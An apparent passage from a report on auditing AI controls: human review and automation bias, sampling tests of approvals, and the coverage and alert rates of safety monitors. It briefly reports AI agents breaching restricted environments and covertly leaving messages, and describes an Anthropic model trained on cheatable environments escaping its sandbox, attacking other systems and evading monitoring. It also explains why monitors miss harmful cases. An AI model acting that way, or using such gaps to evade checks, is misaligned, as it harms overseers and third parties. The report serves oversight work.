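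According to knightmare (2026), in *17,000 個動作，為什麼沒叫醒值班工程師？* (roughly, "17,000 actions: why did nobody wake the on-call engineer?"), the attack on Hugging Face lasted about four and a half days and comprised some 17,000 actions. Hugging Face's tools linked some of the signals but did not escalate them to the on-call staff. At one minute per action, a person would have needed about 283 hours, or seven working weeks, to read them all. OpenAI and Hugging Face, on opposite sides of the same attack, each had signals that did not lead to a timely response.

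Knightmare proposes giving every record from the same task a shared identifier. An unfamiliar network address, a rarely used login and a new program may each look minor in separate systems. If one agent caused all of them within an hour, the on-call engineer should get a single alert listing all three. This cuts the number of alerts without discarding evidence, so it is safer than raising the monitor's threshold.

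Geniar also suggests alerting on changes from the normal level instead of on fixed values. An error rate that has stayed at 2% for a year needs no alert, but a sudden jump from 2% does. This works well for servers but is riskier for AI agents, because misbehaviour that grows slowly can become the normal level. Agents at OpenAI had been leaving messages on the package service for more than six weeks before it went down. If no agent should ever cross a boundary, one crossing should raise an alert.

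When Geniar worked at a hosting company, the whole team met every Monday to review every alert from the past week. They asked whether each one had been useful, whether it had called for action and whether its severity was right, mainly to reduce alerts at night. The same meeting can catch wrongly dismissed alerts if someone who did not make the original decision reviews them. At OpenAI, a Monday meeting would have fallen on June 29, two days after the on-call staff let the evaluation continue and twelve days before the break-in began.

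## Human review that lets errors through

Human review, in which a person checks an AI system's output before anyone acts on it, is on almost every list of AI controls. An organisation can introduce it without building anything, often with existing staff. A reviewer may notice a problem that nobody thought to write a rule about, and review also gives the organisation someone to hold responsible.

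The European Union's data protection law also gives companies a reason to put a person into the process, because it restricts important decisions made solely by automated means. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human oversight as the safeguard that every legal regime relies on. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected job applicants without human review.

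### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs enough time, the right information, the skill to judge it, the authority to refuse, and a reason to look. At the home insurer, where adjusters review every denial that a language model drafts, an adjuster needs the file itself instead of a summary, and enough time to read it. The adjuster must also know the policy well enough to tell when a clause applies, and be able to reject a draft without asking a manager.

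Of the things a reviewer needs, a reason to look for errors is the easiest to overlook. An adjuster who has approved 300 sound drafts in a row will expect the next one to be sound too. If the insurer also ranks adjusters by how many claims they close per hour, it rewards those who approve drafts without reading them.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats oversight as a problem of organisational design first and interface design second. That seems right, since a clearer screen will not help an adjuster who has four minutes to review a file that takes twelve minutes to read.

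"Human oversight" can also mean different jobs. A person might approve each decision, watch the system and step in when something looks wrong, or set its goals and review its overall performance. Only the first arrangement requires a person to review every denial, so an auditor should establish early which one a company means.

### Automation bias

Even a reviewer with time and skill may accept a wrong answer because a machine suggested it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two resulting errors, following incorrect advice (commission) and missing problems that the machine did not flag (omission). An adjuster makes an error of commission by approving a draft denial based on the wrong clause, and an error of omission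 by never looking for a repair bill that the draft failed to mention.

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, measured the first kind among 125 caseworkers at nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. Caseworkers like these help people apply for food stamps, a benefit with complicated rules. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about those rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers had fixed in advance which suggestions were wrong. On the 35 questions that sometimes came with a wrong suggestion, the caseworkers answered correctly at these rates:

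| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% |
| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% |
| All 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% |

The first row shows that three in four caseworkers could answer the easy questions unaided, but fewer than one in three answered them correctly when the chatbot was wrong. Most of those who answered wrongly presumably knew enough to catch the error but didn't, which should worry anyone who relies on human review. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because there were only four easy questions.

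The caseworkers' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation (0.04) with its actual accuracy, and they agreed with it about as often when its accuracy was low as when it was high.

The chatbot still helped on average. Caseworkers scored 49% across all the questions without a chatbot and 73% with one that was 80–93% accurate. A company could truthfully report that its staff do better with its AI tool, even though they are poor at catching the tool's mistakes. The best chatbots were right at least 96% of the time, but the caseworkers who used them scored only 76% because they often rejected correct suggestions. If their review had been the control on those chatbots, it would have added more errors than it removed.

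Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Doctors offered error-free recommendations scored 84.9%, while those offered recommendations with errors planted by the researchers in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show how the doctors would have done alone. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*, only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, which suggests that the effect on those who did was larger than the average across all the doctors.

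Long experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

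Human review, which companies often list as their protection against biased models, can fail to stop that bias. Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose which job applicants to interview. Without AI, or with unbiased AI, participants chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. A reviewer can therefore pass on a model's bias without having any preference of their own, while the company's records show that a human made every choice.

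### Why some studies find much less of it

Other experiments have found smaller effects. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials, and cadets at the West Point military academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested medical experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images and then saw an AI estimate. The experts changed a correct judgement to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The rate was higher when the AI was wrong, since the 560 assessments also include those in which it was right. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting estimates worse.

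Part of the difference may arise because the pathology experts committed to an estimate before they saw the machine's, whereas the caseworkers saw the question and the suggestion together.

Reviewers may also check more carefully when they care about the outcome. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. All four had experts doing tasks that matched their own work, while many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the result. If motivation explains the difference, that would be more encouraging for hospitals than for an insurer whose adjusters handle dozens of strangers' claims a day. But this explanation fits poorly with the radiologists, who were experts doing a familiar task.

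### What makes reviewers catch more

According to *Trusting the Tool*, asking people to decide before they see the machine's recommendation reduces over-reliance. The insurer could have an adjuster read the claim and record "pay" or "deny" before the draft letter appears. This takes nearly as long as deciding the claim without AI, so the insurer might reserve it for large claims and a random share of the rest.

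Warnings about particular cases can also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, along with a traffic light and a score for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Three other language models produced the ratings. Leading models often make the same mistakes, so the light could be green when ChatGPT is wrong and the reviewer most needs a warning.

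Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. People rejected slightly fewer figures when they had to type in the correct one. The insurer should therefore make approving a denial take at least as much work as rejecting it, for example by requiring the adjuster to mark the policy sentence that excludes the loss.

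A small bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. Accountability looks more promising than small bonuses. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

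### Correct warnings that reviewers dismissed

Reviewers can also let errors through by overruling a correct automated warning. Anthropic uses automated monitors to look for flaws in its training environments, such as tasks that a model can pass by cheating, and a person then decides whether each flag is justified. The company found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

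Anthropic has not published how many flags its reviewers wrongly dismissed. But it flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix during its April freeze, so flaws were common enough that treating a flag as probably a false alarm was a poor default.

The company also has not explained why reviewers got these cases wrong. They had more flags than they could handle, and dismissing a flag is normally quicker than repairing an environment. Reviewers may also hear from an environment's owner the same day if they wrongly remove it, but may never learn of the mistake if they wrongly keep it.

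An Anthropic experiment suggests how much such mistakes could matter. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that models had cheated in or could cheat in. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and tried to get around safety monitoring. Anthropic's released models behaved much less badly in the same cybersecurity simulations. A production run with a few overlooked flaws is a much milder case than a run with 80 bad environments, but Anthropic suspects that imperfect quality control contributed to its real incidents.

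Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. An auditor would want to see a second reviewer re-examine a random sample of dismissed flags without knowing the first reviewer's decision. Checking only confirmed flags would never reveal the ones that were wrongly dismissed.

### A signature without a check

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case in a New York federal court, a lawyer used ChatGPT for legal research in 2023 and received citations to court decisions that did not exist. A colleague signed the filing that cited them. Under federal rules, a lawyer's signature certifies that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry into the legal arguments, so the signature was in effect a human review. The judge found that the colleague had read none of the cited cases.

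The airline's lawyers then told the court that they could not find several of the decisions, and the judge ordered the firm to produce them. The firm submitted text that ChatGPT had made up. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

Checking in any legal database would have taken minutes. The signer had the skill and the authority to refuse to sign, but he trusted his colleague and saw no reason to look. Anyone who examined only the signature would have recorded that the review took place.

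Some compliance teams, whose job is to enforce rules, also skip checks on AI output. Hodge (2026), in *Compliance teams failing to check their own AI outputs, says report*, writes that these teams are nearly three times as likely to report a regulatory fine. This does not prove that the skipped checks led to the fines, since a careless team might well skip checks and also be fined for other reasons.

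### What European law asks for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

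No company has to comply with these rules yet. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment that entered into force on July 27, according to the National Law Review. Leaseurope, a European federation of leasing associations, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products. The stand-alone group includes AI used in employment, credit assessment and law enforcement. The insurer's claims tool would probably fall outside it, because the Act's list covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not home insurance claims.

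Critics argue that rules like these do harm. Requiring human oversight, they say, makes a machine easier to approve and buy, because the agency or company can point to a human who has the final say, but it does not make the machine safe if people cannot reliably catch its errors. When something goes wrong, the human reviewer takes the blame for a system they had little chance of correcting. The caseworker experiment supports the claim that people cannot reliably catch a machine's errors, and *Mata v. Avianca* shows that a formal duty to check can achieve little.

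Defenders of human review can reply that the critics have described badly run review. A company can give reviewers more time, make them decide before they see the AI's answer, and measure how many errors they catch. Bodkin and colleagues propose a way to test understanding at AI companies, where staff increasingly approve code that a model has written. An auditor would pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If they could not, they would have to pause work on it until they could. The insurer could similarly hand an adjuster last week's file and ask why the clause excluded the loss.

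The reply is convincing only if someone measures the share of errors that overseers catch and a bad result has consequences. Article 14 sets no minimum for that share, and Bodkin and colleagues note that the article poorly specifies how much overseers must understand. A company could therefore appoint a trained person with a stop button, document everything, and never learn that the person misses most errors. Requiring companies to measure the catch rate and suspend the system when it falls too low would answer much of the criticism.

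### How empty review appears in the records

Comparing the review workload with the time available sometimes reveals poor review before anyone opens a log. The insurer's model drafts 150 denials a week. If a proper review takes 12 minutes, the adjusters need 30 hours a week. If the insurer has set aside only ten, each denial gets four minutes on average, and the control cannot operate as its statement describes, however conscientious the adjusters are.

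Now suppose the log for four weeks shows 600 drafted denials, of which the adjusters approved 594 and overturned 6. The 99% approval rate could mean that the drafts are almost all correct or that the adjusters are not reading them. To find out, a senior adjuster decides a random sample of the same claims without seeing the drafts, and estimates that 10% of the drafted denials, or about 60, were wrong. Even if all six overrides were justified, the adjusters caught at most 10% of the wrong drafts, and at least 54 customers were wrongly denied. If the senior adjuster had found that only 1% of the drafts were wrong, the same log would be consistent with adjusters who caught every error.

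In general, the share of errors that reviewers catch can be no higher than the override rate divided by the model's error rate. People who have not seen the model's answers must measure that error rate. The insurer's weekly accuracy test uses closed claims, and if adjusters closed them by approving the model's drafts, the test would count the model's mistakes as correct.

Each of the usual signs has an innocent explanation that an auditor should rule out:

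| Sign in the records | Innocent explanation | How to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate near 100% | The model is rarely wrong | Have someone decide a sample without seeing the drafts |
| Reviews too short to read the case | Some files are very short | Compare each review time with the length of the file |
| One reviewer never overrides | That reviewer gets easier cases | Compare reviewers whose cases come at random |
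| Planted errors pass | The errors were unreasonably hard to spot | See whether a careful reviewer with enough time finds them |

A review too short for its file proves that nobody read it properly, but a normal review time is little evidence that somebody did. In the experiment by Gosciak and colleagues, caseworkers took a median of about 37 seconds per question with the chatbot and 38 without it, even though wrong suggestions halved their accuracy. Beck and colleagues likewise found almost no relationship between the time people spent and their accuracy. Adjusters who know that the insurer tracks review times can also leave a file open without reading it.

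Planted errors give more direct evidence, but the result depends on which errors the tester plants. Participants in the study by Beck and colleagues caught 82% of figures with altered digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. If the insurer planted only misspelt names and wrong dates, its adjusters might catch four in five and appear to be doing well. An exclusion misread by the model is much more likely to cost customers money, so most of the planted errors should be of that kind.

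## Testing controls carried out by people and procedures

The home insurer's two-person rule requires the head of claims technology or a named deputy to approve every change to the claims tool before it goes live. An auditor can check whether staff followed the rule all year by asking them, watching them, inspecting their records or redoing their work.

### Four kinds of evidence

The PCAOB ranks four methods of testing a control from weakest to strongest: inquiry, observation, inspection of documents and re-performance. It does not accept inquiry alone as enough evidence that a control works.

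An auditor learns little by asking the head of claims technology whether every change gets approved, because careful and careless managers will both say yes. Questions are more useful for finding out what the records leave out, such as who approves urgent fixes at night or what happens when the head is on leave. The auditor can use the answers to decide where to look next.

Observation can show that the approver compares the old prompt with the new one and runs some test claims before approving the change. But it covers only the time the auditor is watching, when people tend to be more careful.

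Auditors can inspect records from the whole year. The Cloud Security Alliance calls for auditors of companies that use AI to request prompt templates, code logs and change tickets, and to check that the tickets include a security review and the business owner's sign-off. Auditors can learn from such records who approved which version and when, but not whether the approver read it.

In re-performance, the auditor has an independent engineer review a change from scratch. If the engineer finds an error that the approver let through, the first review was poor. If the engineer agrees with the approver, the auditor learns less, because most changes are probably sound and someone who read nothing would have approved them too.

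The relative ranking of observation and inspection is debatable. The White House's Office of Management and Budget ranked observation higher in a guide for federal agencies (OMB, 2005). For the insurer, the better method depends on the question. Records are much better evidence of whether approval came before launch on hundreds of occasions, while observation is better evidence of whether the approver reads what they are approving.

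Some controls leave no records to inspect. The insurer's software should stop engineers from approving their own changes, but it may not log the attempts it blocks. The auditor can ask an engineer to try to approve a harmless change of their own, and watch whether the software blocks it.

### Setting up the test

The auditor first fixes the period, here January to December. If the auditor tests in October, November and December still need to be covered. The PCAOB calls this roll-forward work and says that inquiry alone might be enough where the risk that the control has stopped working is low. The insurer makes about 20 changes a month, so about 40 more would follow the October test, and the auditor should sample those as well.

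Next the auditor obtains the population, which is the 240 changes listed in the version history for the year. The *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), which the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) publishes for audits of federal agencies, also requires the auditor to test whether the population is complete and valid. A sample drawn from a list cannot reveal what the list omits. The PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, gives the example of an auditor who asks a company's customers to confirm the debts it has recorded them as owing. This test cannot uncover debts the company failed to record.

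The auditor can compare the version history with the insurer's claims system, which stores the model and prompt version behind each of the 7,800 or so denials drafted in a year. The auditor lists those versions and looks up each one in the history. If one is missing, somebody changed the live system without recording it. This check would miss a version that was live too briefly to draft a denial. It would also miss changes to thresholds and data connections, so for those the auditor needs the server's logs.

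A company with several offices may have more than one population to sample. GAO allows a single sample across locations if their controls are parts of one overall system. If the insurer bought a rival whose engineers approve their own prompts under their own manager, the auditor would need to sample those approvals separately.

The auditor then defines a deviation, before looking at any records. GAO's example, for payments, is an invoice that no authorised person approved and initialled. For the insurer, a change is a deviation if any of these is true:

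- Neither the head nor a deputy named at the time approved it.
- The approval came after the change went live.
- The same person proposed and approved it.
- The version that went live differs from the approved one.
- The insurer cannot produce the record.

Without a definition of a deviation, the auditor and the claims technology team will have to negotiate over each awkward case. Suppose an engineer repairs a broken prompt at 2 a.m. after phoning the head, who records the approval later that morning. Under this definition, that is a deviation. If the insurer thinks such repairs should be allowed, it can add an emergency procedure to the control statement, but the procedure will apply only to future changes.

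### How many changes to test

Suppose a fraction *p* of all changes are deviations. The chance that one randomly chosen change is clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* of them are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The auditor wants a clean sample to be unlikely if the control is failing at rate *p*. For confidence *C*, that means (1 − *p*)^*n* must be no more than 1 − *C*. Taking logarithms gives the smallest sample that will do, assuming the auditor expects to find no deviations:

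*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up

Here *p* is the tolerable deviation rate, the highest rate at which the auditor would still rely on the control.

| Confidence | Tolerable rate 10% | Tolerable rate 5% | Tolerable rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22 | 45 | 230 |
| 95% | 29 | 59 | 299 |

If a control fails 5% of the time, the chance of finding no failures in a sample of 59 is less than 5%. This does not mean that a control with a clean sample of 59 has a 95% chance of working.

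At 95% confidence, the required sample size is about 3/*p*, so it becomes very large when the deviation rate *p* is small. To show that fewer than one case in 10,000 deviates, the auditor would have to test about 30,000 cases and find no deviations.

Small samples provide weaker evidence than they appear to. If 5% of changes are deviations, a sample of 25 will contain none about 28% of the time (0.95^25). An auditor who tests 25 changes, finds no deviations and writes "no exceptions noted" can rule out only deviation rates above about 11% at 95% confidence.

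Auditing guidance mostly recommends larger samples than that for frequent controls. The last column below gives the chance that a control failing 5% of the time would pass, calculated from the formula or its extension to one allowed deviation:

| Guidance | Sample | Deviations allowed | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMB, daily control | 30 | None (assumed) | 21% |
| GAO, legal compliance, controls effective | 32 | None | 19% |
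| GAO, ordinary test of a control | 45 | None | 10% |
| GAO, ordinary test of a control | 78 | 1 | 9% |
| GAO, legal compliance, controls not effective | 58 | None | 5% |
| PCAOB, example | 60 | None | 5% |

GAO generally accepts 90% confidence in tests of controls because its auditors also learn about the controls from walkthroughs, interviews and checks on the accounts. An auditor of an AI control without such additional evidence should probably aim for 95%. For a sample of 60 and a tolerable deviation rate of 5%, the PCAOB treats two deviations as too many and leaves one to the auditor's judgement.

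OMB's guide also gave sample sizes for less frequent controls: ten for a weekly control, three for a monthly one and two for a quarterly one. These were only examples, and OMB (2026) has since replaced the circular that the guide explained. Samples this small offer little protection. If the insurer's analyst skipped the weekly accuracy test in five weeks of the year, a sample of ten weeks would miss all five about a third of the time. Checking all 52 weeks would be better and might take an afternoon.

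The tolerable rate matters more than the confidence level, and auditors of AI should not simply copy 5% from accounting. The PCAOB points out that a payment nobody approved may still be correct, so not every deviation causes an error in the accounts. Similarly, not every deviation causes a wrong denial in the insurer's other main control, in which an adjuster reviews every denial. At a 5% deviation rate, 390 of the year's 7,800 denials would go out without a proper review. If one draft in ten is wrong, about 39 customers would lose money they were owed. An insurer that finds this unacceptable could set the tolerable rate at 1% and test 299 reviews.

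### A sample with one late approval

For the prompt changes, the auditor chooses 90% confidence and a 5% tolerable rate, which requires a sample of 45. GAO's figures assume a population of more than 5,000. For 240 changes, a sample of 41 would be enough, but the auditor still uses 45.

The auditor numbers the changes, draws 45 with a random number generator, and records the generator's starting number so that someone else can reproduce the draw. For each change, the auditor compares the approval time with the launch time in the system logs and checks that the approved text is the text that went live. An independent engineer also re-reviews ten of the changes.

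Forty-four changes pass. The other is a prompt change that went live on August 6, with an approval dated August 17.

One deviation in a sample of 45 changes is a rate of 2.2%, which suggests about five deviations in the whole population. At 90% confidence, however, there could be as many as 18, or 7.5% of all changes, which is more than the 12 allowed by a 5% tolerance. If the sample had contained no deviations, the upper limit would have been 10, within the tolerance.

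Under GAO's rules, the consequence of a deviation depends on what the control is for. If the insurer's rule were a control over financial reporting that the auditor had expected to be low-risk, one deviation in 45 would let the auditor move it to moderate risk, and after two the auditor would judge it ineffective. The rule most closely matches a control over operations, for which one deviation in 45 is enough to judge the control ineffective.

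The insurer's managers could reasonably call this result harsh. The auditor can't rule out that more than 5% of changes deviated, but the sample doesn't show that they did. A control that deviated only 2% of the time would fail this test about 60% of the time. An auditor who expects an occasional slip should therefore plan from the start to test 78 changes and allow one deviation.

Testing another 33 changes now would not let the auditor use the 78-item rule, because GAO does not allow its table to be applied to a sample extended in this way. It tells auditors generally to consult a sampling specialist before extending a sample. The extension would give the control a second chance to pass. With a large population, a control that fails 5% of the time would have about a 14% chance of passing instead of 10%.

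Finding out why the approval was late is more useful, and GAO requires it in any case. The head had been on leave from August 3 to August 14, and nobody had named a deputy. The auditor therefore looks at all six changes from those two weeks and finds that each went live without approval. The head approved them all within ten minutes on the morning of August 17.

A check of the other 234 changes finds no more late approvals. Six deviations in 240 is 2.5%, which is within the tolerance, but calling the control effective for the year would be misleading because it did not operate at all for two weeks. The auditor should report that gap separately and say that approvals came before launch in the rest of the year. The severity of the gap depends on how the six changes affected customers' claims.

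The auditor was also a little lucky, because a random sample of 45 had about a 28% chance of missing all six changes, and the auditor would then have reported that the control worked.

### Testing every change with software

Auditors sample because examining everything usually costs too much. That reason has largely disappeared for questions such as whether approval came before launch. A short script can compare the approval and launch times for 240 changes, or for 240,000, with no sampling error. It would have found all six late approvals in August, whereas a sample could have missed some.

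A script checks only the conditions it was written to check. The PCAOB warns in its sampling standard that an auditor can apply a procedure to every transaction and still miss a serious error, because the procedure was unsuitable or the auditor failed to recognise the error. A script that checks for the head's approval would pass a change that an engineer approved using the head's login, or one that the head approved without reading.

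The data can be wrong too. The PCAOB has amended its evidence rules to cover software analysis of electronic records, aiming to make auditors less likely to sign a report without enough evidence. The amendments apply to financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, so most companies will first be audited under them for their 2026 accounts. When the amendments were adopted, the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, said the board had found auditors breaking existing standards in how they evaluated companies' data and some of the items their software had picked out, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Adopts New Rules for Auditors on Technology-Aided Analysis*.

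Under one of the new requirements, when a company gives its auditor electronic information that it received from outside, the auditor has to understand where the information came from and how the company handled it, and also do some testing (PCAOB, 2025). The insurer's auditor would face this problem with the vendor's list of model updates. If the list arrives as a spreadsheet from the insurer's own engineers, one of them could have removed a row, perhaps while tidying it. The auditor should ask the vendor for the list directly.

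Full testing also produces more exceptions to explain. Suppose the live server's clock runs four minutes behind the approval system's. Every change that went live within four minutes of its approval would appear to have gone live first, and the script might report 30 late approvals. An auditor who dismissed all 30 as clock errors could easily miss a change that really was approved late.

It is probably best for software to check every item for whatever can be determined from the data, and for people to examine a random sample for whatever needs judgement. People should also check by hand some of the items that the software passed, since otherwise nobody would notice a fault in the software.

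### Evidence that is worth less than it seems

Staff sometimes create the record of a control long after they should have carried out the control. Suppose 30 approval forms bear dates from March to September, but the files were all created on the afternoon after the auditor announced the visit. The forms alone are weak evidence that the approvals happened on those dates. Staff can type any date on a form, so the auditor should rely on times that the system recorded and the team cannot edit. A late record can still describe a real approval, and a chat message from the right day might support it. Without such support, GAO and the PCAOB would both ordinarily have the auditor count the item as a deviation.

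Fabricating records also takes less effort than it used to. A language model can write 40 plausible approval notes, each with different reasons, in about a minute. COSO lists synthetic records among the new ways generative AI can assist fraud. Well-written notes are therefore weaker evidence of a careful review than they were a few years ago.

An undated screenshot is also weak evidence. It might show that two-person approval was switched on, but not when, or whether it came from the live system or a test copy. Even a dated screenshot covers only a single moment. The auditor should watch someone open the setting on the live system, and then get the log of every change to that setting during the year.

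The most damaging fault is to let the people under test choose the sample. If the auditor asks the claims technology team for 45 approved changes, the team will naturally send those with complete files, even if everyone is honest, because they are the easiest to find. The auditor is testing whether files are complete, so the sample will be clean however many changes went unapproved. The formula for sample size assumes random selection, so it doesn't apply to a sample chosen this way.

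The same bias can enter when a manager calls a sampled item unusual and offers another in its place. GAO allows a replacement only when the test does not apply to the item, such as a properly cancelled cheque drawn in a test of payment approvals, so a missing file does not qualify. The auditor should also watch someone extract the list of changes, because a filter on the query could remove problematic changes before the sample is drawn.

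If the auditor always tests September, the team will soon keep better records in September than in other months. The PCAOB therefore has auditors vary the timing and type of their tests from year to year.

### When one test is enough

These sample sizes do not apply to controls that ordinary software carries out. The insurer's mailing system, for example, does not send a denial until an adjuster has entered a decision. Such a program behaves the same way under the same conditions, so testing one path a thousand times reveals hardly more than testing it once. The auditor only needs to try sending a denial with no decision and then with each kind of incomplete decision.

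In later years the auditor can use benchmarking, which means confirming only that the program has not changed, for example by checking a reliable report of when engineers last compiled it. The PCAOB allows this only if the company's general controls over program changes, access and computer operations are effective and the auditor continues to test them.

The PCAOB has auditors renew the original test, called the baseline, after a time that depends on the circumstances. OMB's 2005 guide set a maximum of three years. A control can stop working even if its code hasn't changed. In the PCAOB's example, a program that assumes a file holds only positive amounts stops being effective once someone starts entering credits as negative amounts.

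The shortcut fails for the language model that drafts the insurer's letters, most obviously because the insurer changes it 240 times a year. A baseline would last about a day and a half on average, even if the vendor left the model alone. The model may also stop working well when nobody has changed it or its prompt, because it looks up policy wordings in a library and new wordings can change its answers. In the COSO case of the legal team that used AI to find termination clauses, the tool's performance fell because a vendor updated the software that turns scanned pages into text. The team's quarterly monitoring caught the problem, which a single test at launch would have missed, and the team restored the earlier version within 24 hours.

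Even if the insurer froze everything, including the library, one test would be nearly worthless if the model can give different answers to the same claim. With *n* = 1 in the sample-size formula, one correct answer rules out only error rates above 95%, at 95% confidence.

Many AI controls combine the two kinds of component. A filter may use a model to score each piece of text and ordinary code to block anything that scores above 0.8. The auditor can test the blocking code once and then confirm each year that nobody has altered it or the threshold. After every relevant change, the auditor needs to test the scoring on a fresh sample of cases, large enough to estimate how much harmful text the filter catches and how much harmless text it blocks.

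## Testing filters, monitors and sandboxes

A filter or monitor needs two tests, one of coverage (the share of activity on which it was running) and one of performance (how well it distinguishes harmful cases from harmless ones where it runs). A monitor with 95% recall that runs on only 60% of a company's sessions catches 57% of harmful cases if they are equally common in all sessions. It catches a smaller share if they are more common where the monitor is off, as may well be true in experimental systems that nobody has connected to the monitor yet.

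### Whether the safeguard is switched on

Software can check coverage for every session, so the tester doesn't need a sample. The tester takes a list of sessions from billing records, or from the servers that run the model, and looks up each one in the monitor's log. The tester should also split the results by product, model version and day. At a company with a million sessions a day, 99% coverage leaves 10,000 unmonitored, and all of them could belong to one product.

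A log entry shows that the monitor received a session, but not that it checked the whole session or did so in time. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI runs checks at the end of each turn and whenever an agent condenses its earlier work to free up space, both in training runs of its leading models and in internal use of its coding agent. The company is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. An auditor therefore needs the time of each check and the stretch of activity it covered.

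*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends that companies publish the share of model outputs they monitor for each type of use. OpenAI has published part of this. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, it monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, but only "most" workloads for a wider group of models. An auditor would ask which workloads are left out. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) describe an outside check that estimated the share of agents' activity OpenAI monitored, but it covered the system only up to July 21, before the later changes.

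### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company's chat assistant handles a million sessions a day, of which 10 are harmful. The monitor has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. Each day it raises:

- 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 true alerts
- 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alerts

Fewer than 1% of the alerts are true, even though the monitor makes few mistakes, because the base rate (the share of sessions that are harmful) is low. With 100,000 harmless sessions for every harmful one, even a small error rate on the harmless ones produces far more false alerts than true ones.

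If a reviewer needs ten minutes per alert, the day's alerts take 168 hours to review. At six hours of reviewing per shift, the company needs 28 reviewers on duty every day, or about 39 employees working five-day weeks. Each reviewer would read 36 alerts a shift and see a true one about every three days, and people learn to dismiss alerts when so few are true.

Now suppose the company can afford only five reviewers a day. They read 180 alerts, and if they choose them at random, they find fewer than two of the ten harmful sessions. The monitor's recall is still 95%, but the control as a whole catches about 17% of the harmful sessions.

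When staff are short, a monitor with lower recall can be a better control. If engineers made the monitor less sensitive, cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% and recall to 70%, it would raise about 107 alerts a day. Three reviewers could read them all, and the company would catch seven harmful sessions instead of fewer than two.

The company could also have a slower, more thorough model re-examine every alert before a person sees it. If that model kept 95% of the true alerts and 5% of the false ones, reviewers would get about 59 alerts a day, and the company would catch nine harmful sessions. NDTV Profit describes a similar system at OpenAI, in which probes that use little compute screen most activity, a model reviews what they flag, and an investigative agent then reconstructs the suspicious cases. But each added stage can discard a harmful case that an earlier stage flagged.

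Alert volumes can be much lower than in this example. In five months of monitoring its internal coding agents, OpenAI had about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts and none at the highest severity from real conversations, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. That is about seven moderate-severity alerts a day from tens of millions of records, which a small team could handle, and many came from staff deliberately testing the system. The low number is not evidence of high recall, because a monitor that missed most violations would also raise few alerts.

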